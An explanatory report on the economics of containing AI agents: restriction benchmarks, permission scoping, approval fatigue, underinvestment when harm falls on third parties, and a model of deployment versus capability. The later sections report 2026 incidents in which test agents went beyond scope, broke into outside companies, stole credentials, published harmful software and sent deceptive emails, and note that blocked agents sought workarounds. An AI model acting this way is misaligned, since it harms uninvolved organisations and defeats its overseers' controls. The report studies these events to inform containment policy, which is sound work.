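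Under the strict policy, every agent's completion rate fell by between 7 and 18 percentage points, and its running cost rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 finished about 6 fewer of the 89 tasks (7 points), and the cost of running all 89 rose by $77, from $46 to $123. GPT-5.6 Luna finished about 16 fewer (18 points), but its cost rose by only $2, from $13 to $15. Grok's overall loss is therefore smaller if a finished task is worth more than about $8, which is true of most tasks a firm would otherwise give to an engineer.

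Seven tasks became impossible under the strict policy. Six required writing to protected folders, and the seventh needed a file from a website not on the allow-list. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% in the open setting to 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the full policy. So on tasks that remained possible, about three quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights, and the rest from the allow-list and read-only files.

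A drop from 72.5% to 65.1% is a loss of about a tenth of the finished work. If the maintenance agent's finished work were worth $1 million a year, the loss would be roughly $100,000, or two thirds of the cost of tier B. The loss on real maintenance work may be larger or smaller than on benchmark tasks.

Blocked agents seldom gave up. Instead, they tried workarounds and often ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs of two tasks and traced 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source code. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. A firm that counts only failed tasks would miss the added cost.

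The losses were also predictable. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strict policy, and the agents' success rate on these barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). The other 32 tasks needed a new solution, and on these the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to 2.6 times its former level. Before deploying an agent, a firm could run its existing scripts under a proposed restriction to find out which jobs it would make harder. It could then put different jobs in different tiers. The maintenance firm might let its agent analyse old logs on a machine without a network and install updates from a container with an allow-list. That could be cheaper than putting every job in C and safer than putting every job in B.

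The benchmark measured only how much capability the restrictions removed, not how much safer they made anyone. A firm needs both measurements to place a policy on the curve S.

### What narrow credentials cost

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, came closer to measuring both the security gained and the capability lost. Firms often give an agent every permission that an employee in the same role might need. Noyan instead trained a small language model to read each task and grant only the permissions the task needs, out of 15 kinds such as reading a database or sending outside email. The dataset had 600 invented office tasks, 100 of them kept for testing. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 based on how dangerous it is.

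Compared with granting every permission, limiting permissions by role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and also limiting them by task raised this to 84.4%. But at the recommended setting, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and would fail or wait for a person to grant it. The 84.4% counts these mistaken removals as exposure removed, so it somewhat overstates the method's benefit.

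Noyan varied how willing the model was to grant permissions to measure the tradeoff between completing tasks and limiting risk. The table lists the four best settings from loosest to strictest. Leftover risk is the average weight of the unneeded permissions that a task still received.

| Tasks with every permission they needed | Leftover risk | Risk removed per percentage point of tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
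| 84% | 0.97 | – |
| 82% | 0.72 | 0.125 |
| 79% | 0.53 | 0.063 |
| 73% | 0.42 | 0.018 |

The first step removes about seven times as much risk per lost task as the last step does. The proportion of the remaining risk removed per percentage point of tasks lost also falls, from about 14% to about 4%. This is the log-convex shape that guarantees the 37% ceiling, with lost tasks in place of spending. These results support the ceiling only weakly, because each percentage point is one task in a test of 100, and an unneeded permission is not an incident.

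Before running the tests, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need, and at least 90% of granted permissions should be correct, averaged over the 15 kinds. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left more tasks intact (89% at its standard setting), but with a leftover risk of 1.12.

Fixed bans on dangerous combinations of permissions did much worse. Without the task-reading model, they cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A crude rule can therefore have a high k even if it takes almost no effort to write.

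### Delay and computing

The slowdown from stronger isolation usually matters less than the tasks an agent can no longer do. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run under gVisor, a program that sits between a container and the host's kernel and checks every request. gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which is at most about 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the AI model takes to reply. Sequential file reads are 20% to 40% slower, but this has no meaningful effect on response times because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

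Setup takes up a larger share of the work when an agent runs many short programs. *Sandlock* points out that setting up a container or microVM can take disproportionate effort for a 50-millisecond task, and that gVisor can slow down or break the tools programmers use to build software. Its design aims to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions built into the shared kernel.

Some defences make the AI model process more text. Davidovich and colleagues cite figures showing that CaMeL, a 2025 design that enforces a fixed security policy against prompt injection, needs 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text used for billing) and lowers task success by several points. With a cheap model, nearly tripling the bill may still cost less than an hour of an engineer's time. For an agent that runs all day on an expensive model, that increase could be the largest item in the budget.

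### Human approval as a containment choice

The price of human approval is mostly staff time and waiting. The cost function from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ga), gives a rule for how much approval to use. As before, a is the unreviewed share of actions, c the cost of a review, h the harm per isolated unreviewed action and g how strongly errors spread. Setting the derivative to zero gives

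a\* = (c − h) / (2gh),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. (The book writes c_r for c and β for g.) If h exceeds c, the firm should review everything. If h is below c/(1 + 2g), it should review nothing.

The book works through three cases, all with g = 1.5. The medium-stakes agent, whose harm is 0.8 times the review cost, should run 8% of its actions unreviewed, which matches the formula (0.2/2.4 = 0.083). For the low-stakes agent, the book gives a share of 78% and puts harm at a third of the review cost, but an exact third gives 67%. Getting 78% would require g to be about 1.28 or h to be 0.30 times the review cost. The latter is more likely because it keeps g at 1.5 throughout. The high-stakes agent, whose harm exceeds the review cost, should run no actions unreviewed for any positive g.

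The next table shows how much the exact share matters. It gives the cost per action as a multiple of the review cost, with 1.2 as an example of high stakes.

| Harm per action ÷ review cost | Best unreviewed share | Cost at the best share | Cost if everything is reviewed | Cost if nothing is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

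Never reviewing actions costs only about 3% more than the best policy in the low-stakes case, and reviewing every action costs less than 1% more in the medium-stakes case. A firm could therefore sort its agent's actions into those it always reviews and those it never reviews, and lose very little. But putting a medium-stakes action in the never-reviewed group would double its cost.

The model assumes that a review always catches the harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people review an AI assistant's actions by giving 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which the assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. A second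 saw only the actions that an AI reviewer had not cleared. A third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Requests per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| AI reviewer first | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

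People who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision and still let through two in five of the unrequested actions. They also refused about 6% of the necessary ones, which is itself a loss of capability. The AI reviewer cleared eight actions, all necessary, and referred every unrequested one to a person, so a person had approved any that got through in that group. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules also took time, and the study found no reliable saving overall.

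Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

If reviewers catch only a share q of the harm, each reviewed action still causes (1 − q)h of harm, and the best unreviewed share becomes (c − qh)/(2gh). With q at 0.6, the medium-stakes agent should run 22% of its actions unreviewed instead of 8%, and reviewing everything is worthwhile only when harm per action exceeds about 1.7 times the review cost. This is a reason to prefer a hard limit on access for dangerous actions, since extra requests would go to the same inattentive reviewer. A cheap automated reviewer, by contrast, lowers c and can make it worthwhile to check every action, provided that it catches enough of the harm.

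### When people stop reading

The share q is unlikely to stay fixed as the number of requests grows. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read consent requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. A group of 16 is too small for a reliable percentage, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. At Yan's eight seconds each, 300 requests would take 40 minutes.

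Even an attentive reviewer may have too little information to judge a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products now in use show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a firm should not read it as growing trust in the agent. It suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone and carry a stronger warning if it can't. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also reduce the number of requests, which might raise q for those that remain.

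Review time can determine whether an AI system pays for itself. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, simulated the use of language models in security operations centres, where analysts sift through alerts for signs of an attack. With human validation of the models' output, the most accurate models could justify an up-front investment of about 10% of the centre's baseline operating costs. Without validation, the figure rose to 80% to 90%. Removing the cost of redoing the models' mistakes instead raised it only to 20%. The simulation assumes low uncertainty about how well the models work, but its results help explain why firms are tempted to drop review even when errors are costly.

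Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that people tend to disable overly burdensome security or never adopt it. Only 26 of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agents in a sandbox, and another 7 had stopped using one. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

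A firm that compares tiers should therefore use the incident probability it will get after people have reacted to the restrictions. Suppose the maintenance firm buys tier C, and its staff, tired of carrying updates over by hand, run a tenth of the agent's work on an ordinary connected machine with no containment. The yearly chance of an incident is then roughly

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029,

nearly three times what the firm planned for. If they did this with two fifths of the work, the chance would be 0.086, and C would be less safe than B.

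## Why firms spend too little when others bear the harm

The maintenance firm chose its containment by counting only its own loss of $2 million, although an incident would cost other people another $6 million. Economists expect such a firm to underinvest, which means spending less on containment than would minimise the total cost to everyone affected. The argument has four premises:

- An incident harms people other than the deployer.
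- Containment makes incidents less likely.
- Each extra dollar of containment achieves less than the one before.
- The deployer does not pay for the outside loss.

A firm in this position stops spending on containment when the next dollar would save it only a dollar, even though that dollar would also reduce other people's losses. The maintenance firm stops at $100,000, where one more dollar would save the firm one dollar and other people three.

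### The size of the gap

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added the outside loss to the original model. Let γ be the outside loss divided by the own loss, which makes γ equal to 3 for the maintenance firm. An incident then costs everyone together (1 + γ)L, and the best spending for everyone solves

−S′(z, v) × (1 + γ)L = 1.

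The rest of the model stays the same, so the 37% ceiling now applies to the total expected loss. As a share of the firm's own expected loss, the ceiling rises from 1/e to

(1 + γ)/e.

Once γ passes about 1.7, this share exceeds 100%. The amount of spending that is best for everyone may then be more than the firm itself expects to lose, and no firm would spend that much for its own sake. For the maintenance firm, the ceiling rises from $147,000 to $589,000.

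The ceiling on spending rises by 37 cents for each dollar of expected loss to others, but the best level of spending can rise faster. Suppose containment worked a quarter as well per dollar, so that the firm would buy none for its own sake. If others expected to lose $400,000, the same as the firm, the best spending for everyone combined would rise from zero to about $166,000, or 41 cents for each dollar that others expect to lose.

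In the example that Gordon, Loeb and colleagues work through, an outside loss equal to the firm's own loss leads to underinvestment of 52%. That figure depends on their chosen curve, and other curves give other gaps. For the maintenance firm, with its outside loss of $6 million, the best spending is

(√16 − 1) / 0.00001 = $300,000,

three times what it spends. The chance of an incident would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and the total annual cost to everyone from $900,000 to $700,000. But the firm would pay another $200,000 to save itself $100,000, while other people would save $300,000.

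The next table varies the outside loss. The firm spends $100,000 in every row, because its own loss doesn't change.

| Outside loss ÷ own loss (γ) | Best spending for everyone | Total cost at the firm's $100,000 | Total cost at the best spending | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $145,000 | $400,000 | $390,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $183,000 | $500,000 | $466,000 | $34,000 |
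| 3 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| 9 | $532,000 | $2,100,000 | $1,165,000 | $935,000 |

When others lose half as much as the firm does, its choice wastes only about $10,000 a year. The waste grows quickly as others' losses rise relative to the firm's, so underinvestment matters most for agents that can do far more damage outside the firm than inside it.

### Lost output and tiers

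Lost output can lead a firm to spend nothing on containment even when some spending would be best for everyone together. If each dollar of containment also costs the firm three dollars of output (k = 3), the firm spends nothing. The best spending for everyone together is $100,000, which halves the chance of an incident. This would cost the firm $400,000 in spending and lost output but reduce its own losses by only $200,000. Others would save $600,000.

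Among the three tiers, the firm and everyone else want different ones.

| Tier | Total cost to the firm | Expected outside loss | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no added containment | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,600,000 |
| B: container with allow-list | $310,000 | $480,000 | $790,000 |
| C: separate machine, no network | $620,000 | $60,000 | $680,000 |

C is best when everyone's losses are counted, but the firm picks B because it considers only its own. Switching from B to C pays off only if an incident costs more than about $6.43 million. An incident costs $8 million in total, but the firm bears only $2 million of that. Switching would cost the firm another $310,000 a year and save other people $420,000 a year.

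The case for C is fairly fragile, because C stays ahead of B only while its chance of an incident is below about 2.4% a year. If staff run a tenth of the work on an ordinary machine, that chance becomes 2.9%, and B would be better for everyone unless the shortcuts also recovered some of the lost output. The argument that firms underinvest therefore applies only to containment that works in practice.

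### Do returns have to diminish?

The firm never ends up safer than is best for everyone, whatever the shape of the curve. Let z₁ be the firm's choice and z₂ the best spending for everyone. Because z₁ is cheapest for the firm,

S(z₁)L + z₁ ≤ S(z₂)L + z₂.

Because z₂ is cheapest for everyone,

S(z₂)(1 + γ)L + z₂ ≤ S(z₁)(1 + γ)L + z₁.

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves S(z₂) ≤ S(z₁). The proof nowhere uses diminishing returns.

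When containment has smoothly diminishing returns, as in the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm that buys any containment buys too little whenever the outside loss is above zero. When containment comes in tiers, a firm can impose large losses on others and still choose the tier that is best for everyone. The maintenance firm's choice of B, for example, would be best for everyone if the outside loss were less than about $4.43 million.

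### When the firm is the main victim, or overspends

Some agents can harm almost no one but their deployer. If an agent works only on a firm's internal files, and those files contain no one else's data, γ is close to zero and the firm has good reason to protect itself. Even an agent that harms outsiders may also do serious damage to its deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

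A firm can also spend too much. Suppose the maintenance firm's incidents harmed nobody else, and $1.5 million of its $2 million loss was profit from customers who moved to an equally good rival. The rival would gain that $1.5 million, so the loss to society as a whole would be only $500,000. Spending nothing would then be best for society, but the firm would still spend $100,000 to keep its customers. Firms may also overspend on protection that mainly sends attackers to somebody else.

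Neither possibility refutes the argument, but both limit it to deployments where most of the harm falls outside the firm and stays there.

### Reputation, contracts and what customers can see

A deployer may pay for outside harm indirectly, by losing customers or investors. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when it goes public. Such losses can partly substitute for a bill for damages. If an incident also cost the maintenance firm $3 million in business lost to rivals, the firm would act on a loss of $5 million and spend about $216,000. That closes more than half of the gap between $100,000 and $300,000. But $5 million is still less than $6.43 million, so the firm would stay with tier B.

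Reputation probably restrains a famous developer more than it restrains a maintenance contractor whose failures rarely make the news. It also works only when people learn of the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's agents had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic tried to contact all three in late July and reached two, neither of which had noticed. Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

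Google's case took longer to come out. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. The testing firm told the relevant developers in late July, and Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. The underlying difficulty is that reporting such incidents is not always mandatory. In their commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call for better requirements to share information.

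Concern for their reputation can also give firms a reason to stay silent about problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and acknowledges that developers may worry that the findings could damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives had already committed to hosting such evaluators, which should make containment easier to observe. In an early attempt, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident and could not query the model involved.

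Contracts are another way to make the deployer take account of the outside loss. The maintenance firm would lose $100,000 a year by raising its spending to $300,000, and other people would gain $300,000. If all those people are customers, a total price rise between $100,000 and $300,000 would leave both sides better off. With two or three large customers, such a deal seems likely. With 300 customers of equal size, each would gain only $1,000 a year, even before subtracting the price rise, and that may not cover a lawyer's time. Each would also prefer the others to pay, because the same containment protects them all.

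Customers would also need to verify the containment they were paying for. A firm could promise a narrow allow-list and then widen it whenever a job got stuck. Buyers who can't tell tight containment from loose have little reason to pay extra for tight containment, so firms have little reason to provide it.

Contracts don't protect people who have no dealings with the deployer. One company that Anthropic's agents attacked had no link to the test they were running except that its web address matched the name of a made-up company in it. The real company had never heard of the test, so it could not have negotiated over it. The premise that deployers don't pay for the harm they cause is therefore strongest for people with no connection to the deployer, and weakest for a few large customers who can inspect its systems.

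### Who was harmed in the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems. All the incidents happened during tests of the agents' hacking skills. No customer had deployed the agents, so the developers shared the deployer's role with Irregular, the outside firm that ran many of the tests.

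Hugging Face suffered the best-documented harm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. OpenAI later found that its agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The same agents breached four other services, according to Forlini. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they had entered a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal.

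In the most serious of Anthropic's first three incidents, its agent obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the agent published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that it had missed in its first search. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

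Less is public about the other two developers. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, and told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. Google said its three incidents caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

Some of these incidents had the same victim. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the made-up company name in one of its tests matched a real web address, which several clients' models attacked. OpenAI's agents were among those that exploited a real website in this way, although OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data.

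### What the incidents cost, and who paid

No victim appears to have published a figure for its losses, so nobody can calculate γ for these incidents. Hugging Face says it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, with its teams responding around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Estimates of the damage are unlikely to include the few minutes this takes each user.

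The deployer's costs are a little clearer. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips to investigate what its agents had done. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, but that would still have delayed other research. It also paused part of its training of new models, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in late August. OpenAI calls the cost and delay significant but gives no amount.

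Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing so that Hugging Face's community could build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue did not sue. The $100 million is a poor guide to Hugging Face's own loss, because he requested it for future defences rather than as compensation.

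Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached, but did not say who would pay. When The Record published *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not answered questions about whether any victim was considering legal action. Victims therefore bore at least the early costs of the response, and there is no public record of anyone reimbursing them. Whether a court would order reimbursement depends on liability.

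### What containment the firms added

OpenAI began building more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access further, and required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests and training where they use tools. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its safety assumptions. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the testing process, and Meta promised a full account after its investigation.

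Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger isolation for high-risk tests and an automatic check that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment. Outside testers must now commit to practices that include confirming, before every test, that the environment has no unintended internet connection.

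Anthropic had started a larger security effort in April, well before the disclosures. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The reasons it gives mostly concern its own exposure: its new model was a target for well-funded attackers, and its internal use of agents had outgrown its controls. It reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights and customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

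That pattern fits the underinvestment argument well. Anthropic spent heavily where a failure would have hurt Anthropic and its customers, and overlooked the place where a failure hurt third parties. Irregular observes that the security industry's products mostly protect an organisation from attack, and calls the tools for protecting third parties from an organisation's own AI agents "limited". A market that sells to deployers would likely produce this result, since the third parties are not its customers.

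Another explanation is that the firms made mistakes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration errors that left the agents connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks that checking the connections before the tests might have prevented its incidents. Such a check is cheap, and a firm that understood the risk would probably have paid for it to protect its own reputation, even if it didn't care about the harm to others. The underinvestment argument predicts that firms will skip expensive measures that mostly help others, but it doesn't explain as well why they skip cheap ones that would also help themselves.

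Organisations without a profit motive had trouble too, so incentives alone can't explain everything that went wrong that summer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access during tests in July. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of the tests. The Record reports that in some of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model sent deceptive emails to real software developers and planted harmful code in a real project.

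Weak incentives may also contribute to mistakes. People tend to look for errors that would hurt them, so a firm that had to pay for outside losses might have checked those connections sooner. The increase in containment after July doesn't show whether mistakes or incentives caused the earlier underspending. By then, the firms had learned that incidents were more likely than they had thought, and publicity had made each incident more expensive for them. Either change would raise the amount a firm should spend in its own interest, even if it still ignored all outside losses.

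Incidents are rare enough that a firm could easily overlook the risk. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. If each had cost outsiders $1 million, an illustrative figure, the expected outside loss would have been about $21 per run. That looks negligible, but it adds up to $3 million across all the runs.

### What surveys of permissions can show

Surveys suggest that many firms give their agents broad access. In 2025, Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals for *AI agents: The new attack surface*, sponsored by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights. Of these, 80% said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said agents had accessed systems they weren't authorised to use. *The 2026 State of AI in Enterprise Infrastructure Security*, a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders by Teleport, which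 sells access controls, found that 70% gave AI systems more access than a person in the same job would have. Among firms that gave AI too much access, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what each task required.

Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem they measured. Teleport's comparison also doesn't show that loose permissions caused the extra incidents. Firms that use agents more heavily probably grant more access and have more incidents. A firm that has just had an incident may also be more willing to describe its permissions as excessive.

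Even perfectly accurate figures would not prove underinvestment, because broad access may be worth its risk. For example, the maintenance firm buys no containment when lost output is high (k = 3). This is the best choice for everyone if its incidents harm nobody else, but if they cost others $6 million, the firm should be spending $100,000 on containment. A survey of permissions would produce the same answer in both cases.

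A firm may also grant loose permissions because it relies on monitoring instead, or because it has misjudged the danger to itself. Better information could correct that misjudgment without making anyone pay for harm to others. The coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey who thought a sandbox wasn't worth the effort may have been right as far as their own machines were concerned.

To show underinvestment, a study would have to find a restriction that a firm rejected even though its benefit to everyone exceeded its full cost, including lost output. The study could also compare deployments that put similar total amounts at risk but differ in who would bear the loss. If firms restricted agents more tightly when the agents threatened the firms' own systems than when they threatened other people's, and lost output did not explain the difference, that would be much better evidence than any count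 of permissions.

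## Why a more capable agent may call for narrower deployment

The models so far hold the agent's job fixed and calculate how much to spend on containing it. A firm can also reduce its risk by using the agent less. Sukwoong Choi's April 2026 paper *The Security Cost of Intelligence* models both choices and finds that a better AI system can be a reason to deploy AI less widely.

The result depends on authority exposure, the data access, system reach and power to act that a deployed agent has. Suppose the maintenance firm replaces an agent that only installs patches with one that can also diagnose and repair faults. Repairs may require permission to restart services, change settings and read customers' logs, and anyone who hijacks the new agent gets those permissions too.

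### The firm's two choices

The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on defending it, d. It takes three other quantities as given:

- θ is the capability of the AI system.
- μ is organisational readiness, meaning how well the firm's data, staff and processes allow it to use AI.
- λ is loss severity, the damage an incident does at a given level of deployment and capability. It mostly stands for the quality of containment, so better containment means a lower λ.

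(In the Gordon–Loeb model, α and λ meant other things.) Deployment is an index of intensity, so a value above 1 does not mean more than 100%. The firm's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first term is the value of the work that AI does. The second is the difficulty of coordinating AI, which grows as the firm uses more of it. The third is the expected loss, in which α/(α + d) is the probability of an incident and λαθ is the damage. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, and defence closes some of them. The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes that authority exposure grows in proportion to capability.

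To solve the model, hold deployment fixed and find the best defence. The firm adds defence until the last dollar saves a dollar of expected loss:

λθα² / (α + d)² = 1, which gives d\* = α(√(λθ) − 1).

At that level of defence the probability of an incident is 1/√(λθ), whatever the level of deployment, because the firm expands its defences in step with its use of AI. The expected loss is α√(λθ), and together with the defence bill it comes to (2√(λθ) − 1)α. Subtracting this from the value of the work leaves

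π = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2,

which is highest at

α\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

The profit there is half the square of α\*. Without any risk the firm would choose θ + μ.

These formulas hold when λθ is above 1. When λθ is 1 or less, defence never pays for itself, so d\* is zero and α\* = μ + θ(1 − λ). The incident probability in the model is then 1, which means that the firm leaves the extra exposure from AI undefended while its ordinary security continues unchanged, not that an incident is certain.

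### When better AI means less of it

One more unit of capability makes each unit of deployment worth 1 more. It also adds √(λ/θ) to the cost of defence and incidents, which is more than 1 when θ is below λ. Without defence, it adds λ. So if λ is above 1, better AI lowers the best level of deployment until θ reaches λ, and raises it after that. If λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment.

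Choi illustrates this with four industries, using μ = 2 throughout. The values of λ come from the average cost of a data breach in each industry. The table shows the best deployment for three of the four industries.

| Capability (θ) | Retail (λ = 0.71) | Finance (λ = 1.25) | Healthcare (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.76 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 2.13 | 1.10 |
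| 5 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 1.68 |

The healthcare firm cuts its deployment by a third, from 1.50 to 1.00, as capability rises from 0.5 to 2. Deployment then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5, still less than a quarter of the 7 the firm would choose if AI carried no risk.

At θ = 2, healthcare is less likely than retail to have an incident (a probability of 0.50 against 0.84) because it spends much more on defending each unit it deploys. Its total defence spending is 1.00, slightly less than the 1.07 in finance, because it has less to defend. A firm's security budget is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its deployments are.

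An earlier paper, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), studies how fast a society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its risks. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. This result concerns what is best for society, whereas Choi's firm limits deployment in its own interest. Both results depend on damage growing with capability.

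### The sandboxing trap

A firm that would lose money by upgrading may prefer to keep its old system. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap and illustrates it with a choice between an older system (θ = 0.5) and a frontier system (θ = 2).

The healthcare firm keeps its older system because upgrading would cut its profit from 1.13 to 0.50. Upgrading would raise its profit only if the new system's capability exceeded 4.5, nine times that of the old one. The finance firm also keeps its older system, but upgrading would reduce its profit only from 1.76 to 1.69, and a capability of about 2.2 would be enough to reverse the decision. The retail firm and the industrial firm (λ = 1.14) both upgrade.

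The finance firm makes this choice even though its best deployment is already rising with capability at θ = 2, because profit fell as capability rose over the earlier range and has not yet recovered. For the same reason, a firm with λ above 1 will pick either the oldest or the newest system, even if it can choose any system in between.

The trap's name is a little misleading, since good sandboxing is a way out. A firm falls into the trap when it cannot use the frontier system without giving it broad access. Refusing to upgrade is then rational given the firm's current containment, but a manager who sees only an outdated AI system may blame inertia and push for an upgrade that loses money.

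### Defence and containment

The model separates defence spending, d, from containment quality, λ. Defence spending pays for monitoring, detection and response, which lower the probability of an incident and can be adjusted within the year. Containment quality reflects how the firm has divided up its networks and data and designed its permissions, which take years to change. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an approval step counts as containment but behaves more like defence spending.

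Reducing λ cuts the cost of incidents and makes it profitable to use more AI. Suppose the maintenance firm has the same values as healthcare, λ = 2 and μ = 2, and one unit of profit is worth $200,000 a year. These figures are separate from the earlier example. The firm could upgrade its agent from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2, and it could rebuild its permissions and networks to reduce λ to 1. The table shows its yearly profit before subtracting the cost of rebuilding.

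| | Current containment (λ = 2) | Better containment (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent (θ = 0.5) | $225,000 | $400,000 |
| Newer agent (θ = 2) | $100,000 | $472,000 |

If better containment costs $200,000 a year, it isn't worth buying for the older agent, because it adds only $175,000. Upgrading the agent under current containment isn't worth it either. But doing both leaves $272,000, which is more than the present $225,000. A firm could reject two changes that would have paid off together if its security team and AI team propose them separately.

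Choi supposes that lowering λ by an amount I costs a firm mI²/2, where m measures how hard the firm is to reorganise. When m is high, the firm stops before its containment is complete, and Choi calls what remains rational security debt. For the healthcare firm at θ = 2, the best choice is to lower λ only from 2 to about 1.6 when m = 4, but all the way to zero when m = 3.

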